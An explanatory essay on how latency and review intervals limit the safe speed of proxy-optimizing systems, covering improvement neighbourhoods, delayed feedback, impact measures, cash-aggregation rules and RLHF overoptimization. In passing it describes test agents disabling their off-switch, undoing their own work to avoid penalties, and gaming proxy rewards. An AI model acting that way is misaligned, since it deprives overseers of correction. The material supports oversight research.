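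The robot breaks even when revenue and diversity have swapped values, because a swap changes neither the sum nor the sum of the squares. Each attribute has then changed by 2, so the straight-line distance from the initial state is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, slightly less than the curved path of 2.88. Lowering well-being or engagement as well doesn't bring the break-even point any closer. The largest ball around the initial state that fits inside the improvement neighbourhood therefore has radius 2.83. To keep the state inside that ball, she needs to review the slower robot at least every 47 minutes and the faster one at least every 15.

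### Why the neighbourhood shrinks

These intervals hold only for the initial state. If the human reviews the slower robot often and it keeps reducing diversity to raise revenue, the two attributes get closer together. The distance to break-even is always √2 times the difference between them, so it shrinks as well.

| Ad revenue | Diversity | U | Radius of neighbourhood | Longest safe review interval |
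|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 2.83 | 47 minutes |
| 2.5 | 3.71 | 18.21 | 1.71 | 28 minutes |
| 3.0 | 3.32 | 18.32 | 0.45 | 7 minutes |
| 3.1 | 3.22 | 18.32 | 0.17 | Just under 3 minutes |

The proof of Theorem 3 shows why this happens in general. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the paper's supplement, derives a lower bound on the change in utility. If we write g for the gap between the lowest sensitivity in the proxy and the highest outside it, m for the budget moved into the proxy attributes and d for the largest change in any one attribute, the bound has the form

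change in U ≥ gm − Kd²

Here K is a constant that depends on how sharply utility and the budget curve. The first term is the gain from moving budget to where it is worth more, and for small changes it grows in proportion to the distance the robot moves. The second term allows for curvature and grows with the square of the distance, so it is negligible at first but eventually exceeds the gain. When the sensitivities are close together, g is small and this happens at a shorter distance. Halving the gap roughly halves the radius of the neighbourhood, and when the gap is zero there is no guarantee.

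A review interval that is safe at the start may therefore be too long later, even if the robot never speeds up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the process can keep guaranteeing improvement until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, as long as δ is small enough relative to the robot's speed. But in this example no fixed δ is small enough all the way to that point, so the human has to review more and more often or slow the robot down as she approaches it.

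The guaranteed gains can also be small. If the robot always raises revenue by reducing diversity, the guarantee stops applying when both reach 3.16, where U is 18.32. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5 and a utility of 20, so the human has gained less than a sixth of the available improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their guarantee does not specify how much utility is gained.

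### A robot that leaves everything else alone

The paper also considers a robot that never changes the omitted attributes. The proxy and U then rank the states the robot can reach in the same order, so every gain in the proxy is also a gain in U, and the human can reach the best state.

Each time she looks, she puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot trades one for the other. In the example, it starts with revenue and well-being and brings both to 5.83, which raises U to 19.66. Next it trades well-being for diversity until both are 5. Finally it trades revenue for engagement, which leaves all four attributes at 5.

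Speed does no harm here because once the robot has made the best trade between the two attributes, it has nothing more to gain and stays there until the human chooses the next pair. If she reviewed the result only once a year, progress would be slow, but utility would never fall. So the review interval matters in this model only because the robot disturbs things that the proxy omits.

Avoiding the speed limit this way requires someone to ensure that the robot leaves a large and mostly unknown set of attributes unchanged, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult. Existing attempts instead restrict changes to the state of the world as a whole.

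### What the guarantee assumes

The model's most generous assumption is that the human sees the whole state. Her proxy omits diversity because she can include only so many attributes, but she still sees exactly how much diversity there is every time she looks. People who have forgotten an attribute or cannot measure it are in a much worse position. Suppose she can see only ad revenue. It rises steadily from 2 to its maximum of 10, so she has no reason to intervene. When it reaches 10, the other three attributes are at zero and U is 10. The shortest route to that state has a length of 13.7, so even the slower robot could complete it in under four hours, however often she checked the revenue.

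She also has to know which attributes are most sensitive. Suppose that in the initial state she chooses the community's well-being as the proxy because it is already high. The robot could raise it from 8 to 8.2 by cutting revenue from 2 to 0.87. This is efficient, but U falls from the start, reaching 17.07. That proxy has no improvement neighbourhood, so reviewing more often would only help her stop sooner. Small errors about sensitivity can mislead her just as much when the sensitivities are close together, which is also when the neighbourhood is smallest.

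The mathematics also assumes that utility changes smoothly. Suppose the community collapses if diversity drops below 3.9. A robot that trades diversity for revenue crosses this threshold after moving only 0.21, so the slower robot would need a review every three and a half minutes instead of every 47. Smoothness guarantees that some improvement neighbourhood exists, but not that it is large enough to be useful. Everything in the model is also reversible. The human whose robot nearly eliminated well-being recovered all of it an hour later, but real communities rarely recover like this.

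The model also assumes that she can always stop the robot or change its objective. The paper says that the robot must not hinder her, and the dissertation acknowledges that the interactive version simply assumed she had this power. Later chapters study how a robot's uncertainty about its goal could give it a reason to seek oversight.

Finally, the model assumes that the human's decisions take effect the moment she looks. If they take effect after a latency τ, the distance to compare with the neighbourhood becomes ε(δ + τ). Suppose the slower robot raises revenue by lowering well-being, and a correction based on the first hourly look takes another 90 minutes to take effect. By then the robot has moved 9.0 and U is 17.9, so the gain she saw at that look has turned into a loss.

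The slower robot moves 2.83 in 47 minutes, so if corrections take longer than that, it can leave the initial neighbourhood even if the human watches it constantly. For the faster robot, the limit is about 16 minutes. Keeping ε(δ + τ) below 2.83 isn't quite enough to restore the guarantee, because by the time a new proxy takes effect, the robot is in a different state, whose neighbourhood may be smaller, and the most sensitive attribute may have changed.

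Hadfield-Menell argues that companies should design their AI processes to reduce the delay between identifying unexpected consequences and adjusting the system's behavior. His advice fits this larger version of the condition better than it fits the original.

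## Acting on out-of-date information

Latency causes trouble even for a system whose goal is exactly right. Someone adjusting a shower knows what temperature she wants, yet she may swing between scalding and freezing because the water reaching her left the tap several seconds ago. Whether she settles on the right temperature depends on how far she turns the tap before she feels the result. Smaller turns hardly help if she makes more of them in that time.

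### The shower equation

Suppose the water takes τ = 4 seconds to travel from the tap to her skin. Let x(t) be the temperature of the mix at the tap, in degrees above what she wants. At time t she feels x(t − τ), and she turns the tap against that error, faster when the error is larger:

x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

The constant k measures how strongly she reacts. The product kτ is the share of a steady error she corrects during one latency period.

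Suppose the water has been 10°C too cold for a while. If k is 0.05 per second, kτ is 0.2. She warms the mix by 2°C in the 4 seconds before the first warmer water reaches her, and the temperature then settles smoothly. If k is 0.5 per second, kτ is 2. She warms the mix by 20°C in the same 4 seconds, which makes it 10°C too hot. She keeps heating it until it is 15°C too hot, because the water reaching her is still too cold. Her next correction makes it 21°C too cold, and the swings keep growing until the tap reaches the end of its range.

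*An exact solution for a non-autonomous delay differential equation* (Ohira, 2025) gives the exact condition. For positive k, the error dies away if and only if kτ is below π/2, about 1.57. This threshold comes from a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, x(t) = cos(ωt). Substituting it into the equation gives −ω sin(ωt) on the left and −k cos(ωt − ωτ) on the right. If ωτ = π/2, the right side becomes −k sin(ωt), so the two sides match when k = ω, which gives kτ = π/2. With almost no delay every error dies away, and as kτ rises, growth can begin only at a value that allows a steady swing. The smallest such value is π/2.

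A full swing takes 4τ, or 16 seconds in this shower. Her information is a quarter of a cycle old, so she is heating the mix fastest when it passes the right temperature.

The shower temperature can overshoot even when kτ is below the limit. A smooth decay, x(t) = e^(−rt), fits the equation only if kτ = rτe^(−rτ), and the right side is never more than 1/e, about 0.37. When kτ is between 0.37 and 1.57, the temperature overshoots repeatedly, by less each time.

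So far she has slowed down as the water came closer to the right temperature. Suppose instead that a motor changes the temperature of the mix at a fixed rate ε, warming it when the measured temperature is too low and cooling it when it is too high. After the mix passes the right temperature, the motor keeps going for another τ seconds, so the mix overshoots by ετ. The motor then reverses, and the mix keeps overshooting by the same amount on alternate sides forever. If the motor also reads the temperature only every δ seconds, the overshoot can reach ε(δ + τ), which is the bound on the effective step size. At 1°C per second with a 4-second latency and continuous readings, the mix swings 4°C each way, whether the motor moves smoothly or in steps of a hundredth of a degree.

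### Many small turns

Now let her adjust the tap by hand again, in separate turns, with d turns in the time the water takes to arrive. Each turn removes a fraction η of the error she feels:

x(n + 1) = x(n) − η x(n − d)

The limit on η comes from looking for a steady swing again. Put x(n) = zⁿ, where z is a complex number of size 1 at an angle θ. The equation becomes z^d (z − 1) = −η. The number z − 1 has size 2 sin(θ/2) and angle θ/2 + π/2, while −η has angle π. Matching the angles gives dθ + θ/2 + π/2 = π, so θ = π/(2d + 1). Matching the sizes then gives

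η = 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)) = 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1))

and the error dies away when η is below this value.

| Turns per latency period (d) | Time between turns | Limit on each turn (η) | Limit on the total (ηd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 s | 0.149 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 0.04 s | 0.0156 | 1.56 |

Between the first row and the last, the largest safe turn shrinks by a factor of 64, but the total she can safely turn in a latency period rises by little more than half. However finely she divides her turns, the total never passes π/2. It rises slightly because separate turns add their own delay of about half the time between turns. If we count this extra half of one turn, the totals are 1.50, 1.57 and 1.57.

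We can also keep each turn at a tenth of the felt error and change only how often the turns happen. She can make 15 turns per latency period without the swings growing, but at 16 they start to grow. A machine that makes 100 such turns per latency period makes the swings almost four times larger every 4 seconds. Each turn corrects the same fraction of the felt error in both cases, so nobody could tell the safe controller from the dangerous one by examining single turns.

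### Gradient descent with old gradients

The same equation comes up in training machine-learning models. Training usually uses gradient descent, which computes the slope, or gradient, of a loss (a measure of the model's mistakes) and takes a small step downhill. When many processors share the work, one may read the model and compute a gradient while others are changing the model. By the time that gradient arrives, the model is no longer the version it was computed from.

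Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro (2018), in *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates*, studied the simple case where every gradient is d steps old and the loss is a quadratic bowl, so the slope in each direction is proportional to the distance from the bottom. Each direction therefore follows the equation for separate turns, with η equal to the step size times the curvature in that direction. They prove that the error never exceeds its initial size if ηd is at most 1, which fits the exact limits in the table.

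The steepest direction limits how large a step is safe, and the flattest direction determines how long the descent takes. Suppose the steepest direction has 100 times the curvature of the flattest. Without delay, a step that removes all the error in the steepest direction removes 1% of it in the flattest, so reducing the error there to 1% of its starting value takes about 460 steps. If the gradients are 100 steps old, the steps have to be about 100 times smaller, and the same progress takes about 46,000 steps.

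Arjevani and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows in proportion to the delay. Up to constant factors, the method does no better than one that takes a step, waits d rounds for the gradient at its new position, and then steps again. They also show that no standard gradient-based method can avoid this proportional growth in the worst case, however it combines the old gradients. In the earlier driving example, the learner who stops to wait for directions arrives about as soon as one who drives on while waiting.

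Their other main result points the opposite way. In practice, a processor estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data, so each estimate contains noise. For a bowl with smallest curvature λ and largest curvature μ, they show that the expected loss above the minimum after n steps is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

σ²/(λn) + μD² exp(−λn/(10μd))

when the step size is well chosen. Here σ² bounds the variance of the noise and D is the initial distance from the bottom. The delay d appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially, while the noise term shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. After enough steps almost all the remaining error comes from noise, and the cost of the delay becomes negligible. The delay can even be nearly as long as the whole run. If some directions are almost flat, so that λ has no useful lower limit, the delay can still grow to about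 √n without much cost.

The reason is that noise already requires small steps. Suppose the bather's thermometer is typically off by 5°C at random, and she wants to hold the mix within about 0.1°C. Turning the tap by a fraction η of each reading makes the mix wobble randomly by about √(η/2) times the reading error, so she needs η to be about 0.0008. With 100 turns per latency period, she then corrects only 8% of an error before she sees the effect, about a twentieth of the limit. The mix hardly changes in that time, so an old reading is almost as good as a new one. Correcting a large initial error takes her well over a thousand turns, so a delay of 100 turns adds little.

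So delay does little harm here because the effective step size is already small. The theorem for noisy gradients still assumes a step no larger than 1/(20μ(d + 1)), and a system that takes larger steps can still become unstable. Stich and Karimireddy (2019), in *The Error-Feedback Framework*, found the same pattern for a much wider class of losses, including ones with many separate valleys. Delay slows only the part of the progress that doesn't depend on noise, and the allowed step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/d.

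Averaging also works only because the errors are random and tend to cancel out. The errors of a proxy objective add up because they are all in the same direction.

### Machines that work alone between synchronizations

In federated learning, many machines, such as phones or computers in different hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each machine copies the current model and takes K steps on its own data. A server then averages the results and sends out the average to start the next round.

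Stich and Karimireddy group this method with delayed gradients, but each machine has an up-to-date gradient for its own data at every step. It receives no information about the other machines' data until the next round, so its local loss resembles a proxy objective and synchronization resembles a review. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "client drift" for machines moving towards their own optima instead of the shared one.

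Suppose two hospitals train a shared model with one adjustable number, x. On hospital A's data the loss is 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. On hospital B's data it is 0.5(x − 8)², which is lowest at x = 8. A's loss rises three times as fast as B's when x moves away from its minimum, and the combined loss is lowest at x = 2. The value that training settles on depends on how much each hospital trains between rounds.

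| Local step size | Steps between rounds (K) | K × local step size | Where x settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.14 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.15 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 3.20 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 4.00 |

With very long runs, each hospital reaches its own optimum before every round, and the average is 4. Making the steps ten times smaller doesn't help if each hospital takes ten times as many, as the second and third rows show.

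Karimireddy and colleagues define the "effective step-size" as the product of K, the local step size and a multiplier that the server applies. Their proof that the training converges requires the local step size to be at most a constant divided by K, so the product stays below a fixed limit however many steps the machines take. If the machines' data differ and there is no noise, Karimireddy and colleagues' bound on the drift distance grows roughly in proportion to the product. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Gradient Tracking with Local Steps*, find the same product in networks without a central server, where machines exchange results only with their neighbors.

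This use of the term is close to the one in earlier sections, with the local step size in place of *a*. In training, however, the step size is a multiplier on the slope, not a distance, so a machine moves farther with the same step size where its loss is steeper.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the effect on images of handwritten characters. They divided the images among 100 machines and counted the rounds that a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. In one condition they sorted the images by character, so different machines held different characters. In the others they distributed 10% or all of the images at random.

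| Steps between rounds | Rounds, sorted data | Rounds, 10% random | Rounds, all random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| 25 | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| 50 | 711 | 25 | 6 |
| 100 | Over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |

With sorted data, the machines needed more rounds as they did more work in each one, while with random data they needed far fewer. The middle column is encouraging because a 10% overlap was enough to make long runs useful. But 50% accuracy is a modest target. In the hospital example, drift does harm by shifting the point where training ends up, so a test of early progress may miss much of it.

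In *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the case where all machines draw on the same data. If the server simply averages the results, the local step size no longer has to shrink as K grows, and drift remains only in a term caused by noise. So the strict cap on K times the step size applies when the machines' goals differ, and a machine with the right goal and fresh gradients can safely work alone for much longer. In their experiments, they trained language models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters with 50 or 500 steps between rounds.

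### Late information and a wrong goal

The bather has the right goal but acts on late information. The hospitals' information is current, but it measures progress toward goals that are only partly right. An AI system with a proxy objective and a slow human reviewer can have both problems, as the faster recommender in the earlier example did.

Giving a system faster feedback solves only the problem of late information. A recommender may receive revenue figures every second, while its designers learn about community well-being once a year. It can then control revenue precisely, but it may still seriously harm well-being for a year before anyone corrects it.

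The shower equation also makes a proxy optimizer look safer than it is. The bather turns the tap more gently as the water approaches the right temperature, but nothing in its objective makes a proxy optimizer slow down when an omitted attribute reaches a good level. The fixed-speed motor is a better comparison, though even the motor reverses on its own once it detects the error. A proxy optimizer keeps going until someone changes its objective or stops it.

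The number π/2 has no special meaning for AI systems because it comes from one equation, in which the response is proportional to the error and the delay is constant. In AI systems too, though, a controller has to limit its total movement per latency period, and dividing the movement into smaller actions barely relaxes the limit.

### Predicting the present

The bather can do better by remembering the turns she has already made. The mix at the tap now equals the mix she feels plus all the changes she made in the last τ seconds. If she knows how much each turn changes the temperature, she can work out x(t) exactly and respond to it instead of to what she feels. The equation becomes x′(t) = −k x(t), and its solution settles for any positive k.

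Her prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose she counts only a fraction m of the true effect of her recent turns. Her estimate of the present error is then m x(t) + (1 − m) x(t − τ), so

x′(t) = −k [m x(t) + (1 − m) x(t − τ)]

This is a case of Hayes' equation, the standard equation that Ohira extends. Solving for a steady swing as before, we find that the limit on kτ rises from 1.57 with no prediction to 2.70 when m is 0.25 and 5.14 when m is 0.4. There is no limit when m is 0.5 or more. Stability is more sensitive to errors about timing. If she counts her turns in full but overestimates the water's delay by 20%, a limit returns at a kτ of about 7.4.

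This kind of prediction covers only the effects of her own turns. If someone elsewhere in the house runs a bath and the hot water weakens, she still finds out τ seconds later.

Karimireddy and colleagues offer a similar remedy for client drift. Each machine estimates how its gradient differs from the average over all machines and corrects every local step by that difference. In the hospital example, the slopes at x = 2 are 6 for hospital A and −6 for hospital B, so their average is zero. Subtracting each hospital's difference from the average makes both slopes zero at x = 2, so local steps no longer move either hospital's model away from the shared optimum between rounds. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the method as learning a correction that makes each machine's gradient zero at the shared optimum.

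The machines estimate the correction from earlier rounds, so it is also somewhat out of date. It works if the gradients have changed little since then. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the remaining error depends on the quality of this estimate, not on how much the machines' data differ. On the sorted characters, machines that used the correction needed 77 rounds with 5 local steps, 152 with 25, 286 with 50 and 266 with 100. They needed far fewer rounds than machines without the correction, but still over three times as many with 50 local steps as with 5.

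The correction is possible because every round gives feedback on the whole shared goal. People who oversee a proxy optimizer may have no such feedback on an attribute that nobody measures, and a forecast based only on the measured quantities would not warn them about it. Prediction is more promising for things that people know about but observe late. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have forecast demand instead of waiting six months for the sales figures. This would have protected him as long as the forecast was good, but a forecast based on past sales is least reliable when demand starts to fall, which is when he most needs to stop production.

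## Limits on single actions and how small actions add up

Forecasts can fail, so people also limit what a system may do. The simplest limit applies to one action at a time. A bank might let a payments program send up to $1,000 per transfer and require a clerk's approval for anything larger. This rule is easy to apply because everyone can tell what counts as one transfer, the bank can refuse it before any money moves, and nobody has to keep track of earlier transfers.

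Some single actions are also disastrous at any pace. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers gave it the wrong reward. Even if the designers correct the reward immediately, the equipment stays broken. Reviewing the robot more often would not help, because the effective step size can't be smaller than the largest single action. So a limit on single actions is worth having, but it would still let the payments program send 1,000 transfers of $1,000 in a minute.

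### Three rules for a thousand actions

Consider three rules for a system that can take 1,000 actions of size 1. The first forbids any action larger than 1. The second gives the system a reward of 1 for completing its plan, minus 0.01 for every unit it moves. The third keeps the system within 100 units of a fixed starting point.

| Plan | Cap on each action | Summed penalty | Cap on distance from start |
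|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actions in one direction | Allowed, ends 1,000 away | Not worthwhile (penalty 10) | Stops 100 away |
| 1,000 actions in random directions | Allowed, typically ends 32 away | Not worthwhile (penalty 10) | Almost always allowed |
| Ten round trips, 50 out and 50 back | Allowed, ends at the start | Not worthwhile (penalty 10) | Allowed |
| One action of size 50 | Forbidden | Worthwhile (penalty 0.5) | Allowed |

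The first rule is the only one that stops the single large action and the only one that lets the system travel 1,000 units. The summed penalty is the same for a round trip as for a one-way trip of the same total length, even if the round trip leaves everything as it was.

The summed penalty keeps the system from moving far here only because the system earns its reward once. Suppose it earns 0.02 for every action instead, as a recommender might earn revenue from every advertisement. Each action then brings a net gain of 0.01, so the system takes all 1,000 and ends 1,000 units away. If the designers raise the penalty to 0.03, it does nothing. No penalty rate makes it stop partway, because every action earns the same reward and incurs the same penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that designers who start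 with a heavy penalty and gradually lower it may similarly go straight from a system that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

The penalty must also not encourage the system to split a large action into small ones. If it grew with the square of an action's size, one action of size 50 would incur 50 times the total penalty of 50 actions of size 1. A penalty proportional to distance avoids this, because the lengths of a path's parts always add up to at least the straight-line distance. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) applies this inequality to agents that revise their own software. Scores there run from 0 to 1, so the final agent's scores can differ from the original's by at most 1 on average, but the sum of the changes from each revision can exceed 1.

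Another possible rule requires each action to be close to what a trusted system would have done. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) calculates how such differences add up between an agent and a version of it with a compressed memory. If the probabilities of their next actions differ by at most 1% at every step, the probabilities of their whole sequences of actions can differ by up to 1 − 0.99ⁿ after n steps. This limit is 63% after 100 steps and more than 99.99% after 1,000.

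### What to compare the world with

Researchers have tried to build such penalties into AI systems. An impact measure is a penalty for changing the surroundings, whatever the task. It is a practical substitute for the ideal robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model that leaves every omitted attribute alone. Lindner and colleagues write the general form as

reward − λ × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

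where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose both the baseline and the way to measure distance.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures distance from the baseline as the average loss in how easily the system can reach each possible state, and uses that distance as the penalty. Pushing a box into a corner incurs a larger penalty than pushing it along a wall, because every state with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable. Turner and colleagues instead give the system a set of auxiliary goals and penalize both gains and losses in how well it could achieve them. They include gains because a system that avoids being switched off gains ability but becomes harder to correct.

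The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the system's actions. Krakovna and colleagues tested a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer. With their distance measure and this baseline, the system took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have counted as a change.

A second baseline is the world as it would be if the system had never acted. With this baseline, the customer eats in both versions, so the system has no reason to interfere. But in another test, the system earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. In the baseline world the vase was broken, so an intact vase kept adding to the penalty. The system collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

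The third choice, called the stepwise inaction baseline, is the world if the system had skipped only its latest action. The system is then penalized once for the rescue and not penalized afterwards because the vase is intact. In Turner and colleagues' five small test worlds, their method passed every test with this baseline. It failed two tests when the baseline was the starting state, and only the vase test when the baseline was the world in which the system had never acted. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still chooses the stepwise baseline for much the same reasons.

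### Gradual change and the stepwise baseline

The stepwise baseline moves with the system, so each comparison starts from whatever state the earlier actions have produced. Turner and colleagues' full formula shows what this means for gradual change:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the task reward, Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the system could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The divisor is the system's total ability in its current state, but designers can use the penalty for some mild action instead.

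Suppose each action reduces every ability by 1%. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, the penalty for each action is 0.0067. The divisor shrinks along with the abilities, so the penalty for the thousandth action is no larger than for the first, even though less than 0.01% of the original ability is left by then. The 1,000 penalties add up to 6.7, whereas the penalty for destroying everything in one action would be about 0.67. The penalty therefore discourages gradual destruction if the system receives a single reward of 1 at the end. But if it receives 0.01 for every action, each reward exceeds the penalty, so the system continues.

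The formula therefore penalizes gradual change but doesn't cap it. Turner and colleagues' experiments don't show how much this matters, because each run lasted at most 20 steps and tested for one specific side effect.

Comparing single actions can also miss delayed effects. In one test, the system is shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch now seems to change little compared with waiting one step, because the system could still disable it on the next step. If the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, the unscaled penalty for disabling the switch is 1. It would be 250, at the discount rate used in the experiments, if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. A version that used the one-step comparison disabled the switch. The version that passed the test compared the predicted results of taking the action and then doing nothing for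 several steps with those of doing nothing throughout.

Both teams chose the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting, not because they consider gradual change harmless. Krakovna and colleagues explain that each transition is "penalized only once, at the same time as it is rewarded", so the system gains nothing by undoing its work. Turner and colleagues add that doing nothing is never penalized, and that the moving baseline accounts for how people respond to what the system has done.

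Krakovna later pointed out a drawback of this choice. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (posted as Vika, 2020), she imagined a car that accelerates and will then run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. A system that predicts delayed effects is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it stops later. At the light, the default is to keep cruising, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty, while braking probably does. Some offsetting of earlier actions is therefore desirable.

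She suggested returning to the baseline of never having acted and rewarding the system for as long as the task stays done, so that it keeps the vase safe. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that a system that keeps earning rewards has a reason to resist shutdown. Her other suggestion was to restart the baseline each time the system earns a reward. She notes that this suits systems that seldom earn one. A system that earns revenue from every action would restart its baseline after every action, which is the same as using the stepwise baseline.

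### How banks add up cash

US rules on reporting cash have to account for small transactions that add up. A bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). If this were the only rule, a customer could deposit $12,000 without a report by splitting it into two deposits of $6,000.

The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, prevents this. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that either the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must also combine transactions made at different branches, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from US bank regulators. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, according to the Code of Federal Regulations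 (2014).

A customer could still deposit $9,000 on each of 20 business days, $180,000 in all, without exceeding the daily total that triggers a report. The next section of the regulations therefore forbids structuring transactions to evade the reports. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also adds up certain related cash payments over 12 months.

These rules require a report but don't stop the customer from making the deposit. They would only partly work for AI systems, because the ban on splitting deposits depends on the customer's purpose. An optimizer might deposit $9,000 a day because that plan scores best, and it would be hard to tell whether it meant to evade the reporting requirement. A limit for AI systems should therefore not depend on the system's purpose.

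### A limit for each interval

A limit per interval caps a system's total movement between reviews. Suppose the cap is 100 units and a person reviews the system every hour. If the system takes one action of size 1 per second, it reaches the cap in 100 seconds and must wait for the next review. If it divides each action into a hundred parts, it still has to stop at 100 units. The designers should also keep the cap on single actions, because a single action smaller than 100 units could still be disastrous.

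The interval has to include feedback latency. With hourly reviews and 90 minutes of latency, a mistake made just after the noon review lasts until 2:30. By then the system may have used three hourly allowances and moved 300 units. To keep the effective step size at 100, the designers could cut each hourly allowance to 33, or they could renew the allowance only after the reviewer approves the current state and any correction has taken effect. Under the second option, the system would also stop once it used up its allowance if nobody reviewed it.

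Restarting the baseline at each review also makes it easier to choose a baseline. The system's movement since the last review is the difference between the actual world and the world as it would be had the system done nothing since. Small actions still add up within the hour, but nobody has to guess what the world would look like if the system had been off for a year. Lindner and colleagues point out that such guesses are poor in chaotic environments, where even a harmless action can eventually change the weather. Like the effective step size, the limit should apply to the farthest point the system reaches between reviews, so that the system gains nothing by putting the vase back just before the next one.

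Doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty when measured against that baseline. A stopped system therefore needs a safe default, such as pulling over or handing control to a person. The reviewer should also sometimes compare the current state with a much older one, or she may approve a long series of changes that each look acceptable, like the weekly pressure losses of the leaking tire.

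### Different kinds of change and many agents

A limit on total change needs a common unit, and Lindner and colleagues show that a crude unit can favor the more harmful action. If designers penalize the system running a chemical plant for the mass of the plant's waste, the system may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless gas.

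Lost ability is one possible common unit, since deleted files and broken equipment both stop people from doing things. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) takes this approach by rewarding a system for preserving its ability to perform possible future tasks. In Turner and colleagues' tests, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effects they looked for. But those tests used tiny simulated worlds, and a system's own abilities may be a poor guide to what people lose. Designers could instead cap each kind of change separately, as the cash rules do with deposits and withdrawals. Separate caps are easier to check, but a kind of change that nobody listed would have no cap.

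The total must also cover every agent that acts on the same part of the world, because separate allowances add up. The agents could share one allowance, but then each must reserve its part before acting. If they only checked a total that was a minute old, they could all use the same remaining units.

Someone also has to decide which agents to count together. Banks face this question with companies that have the same owner. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses* (2012) describes a ruling about a man who owned three incorporated businesses and regularly used money from one business's account to pay the others' expenses. An AI agent may similarly start other agents to do part of its work.

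*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes a penalty that doesn't depend on who acted. It compares many variables in the current world with their expected values if the system had never been turned on, so changes made by a subagent count in full. The same comparison could measure a group of agents against a world in which none had acted since the last review. Reviewers wouldn't need to trace each change to a particular agent, but they would need a good estimate of what would have happened in that period if none of the agents had acted.

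## How far a model moves before its training feedback is renewed

A limit on how far a system may move between reviews is useful only if someone can measure that movement. This is hard for most systems, but developers can estimate it for a language model in training from the model's own probabilities. Researchers have also tested what happens when fresh feedback arrives during training.

Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, divide it into three stages. First, the language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. Second, developers train a reward model, a separate network that gives every answer a score. They fit the scores so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

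1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

When answer A scores one point higher than another answer, people prefer A about 73% of the time. In the third stage, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, this stage takes 6,000 small steps, with no new judgments until it ends.

The reward model is a proxy objective that is fairly accurate for answers like the ones people compared, but less reliable for others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If the longer answers in the comparisons were always better, the reward model learns to favor length, and the language model may keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping, even if each update adds only a little.

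*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising but the answers improve by human standards only for a while and then often get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law. In the terms used earlier, one update is an action and a new round of judgments is a feedback opportunity. The improvement neighbourhood is the range of models for which a higher score still means better answers.

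### Distance from the judged model

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of the new model's probability divided by the old model's. Then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new model's probability:

KL = Σ p_new × ln(p_new ÷ p_old)

KL is zero if the two models are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

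Suppose a model can give only a long or a short answer to a prompt, and at first gives each half the time. Each update makes the long answer one percentage point more likely. After 40 updates, the model gives the long answer 90% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

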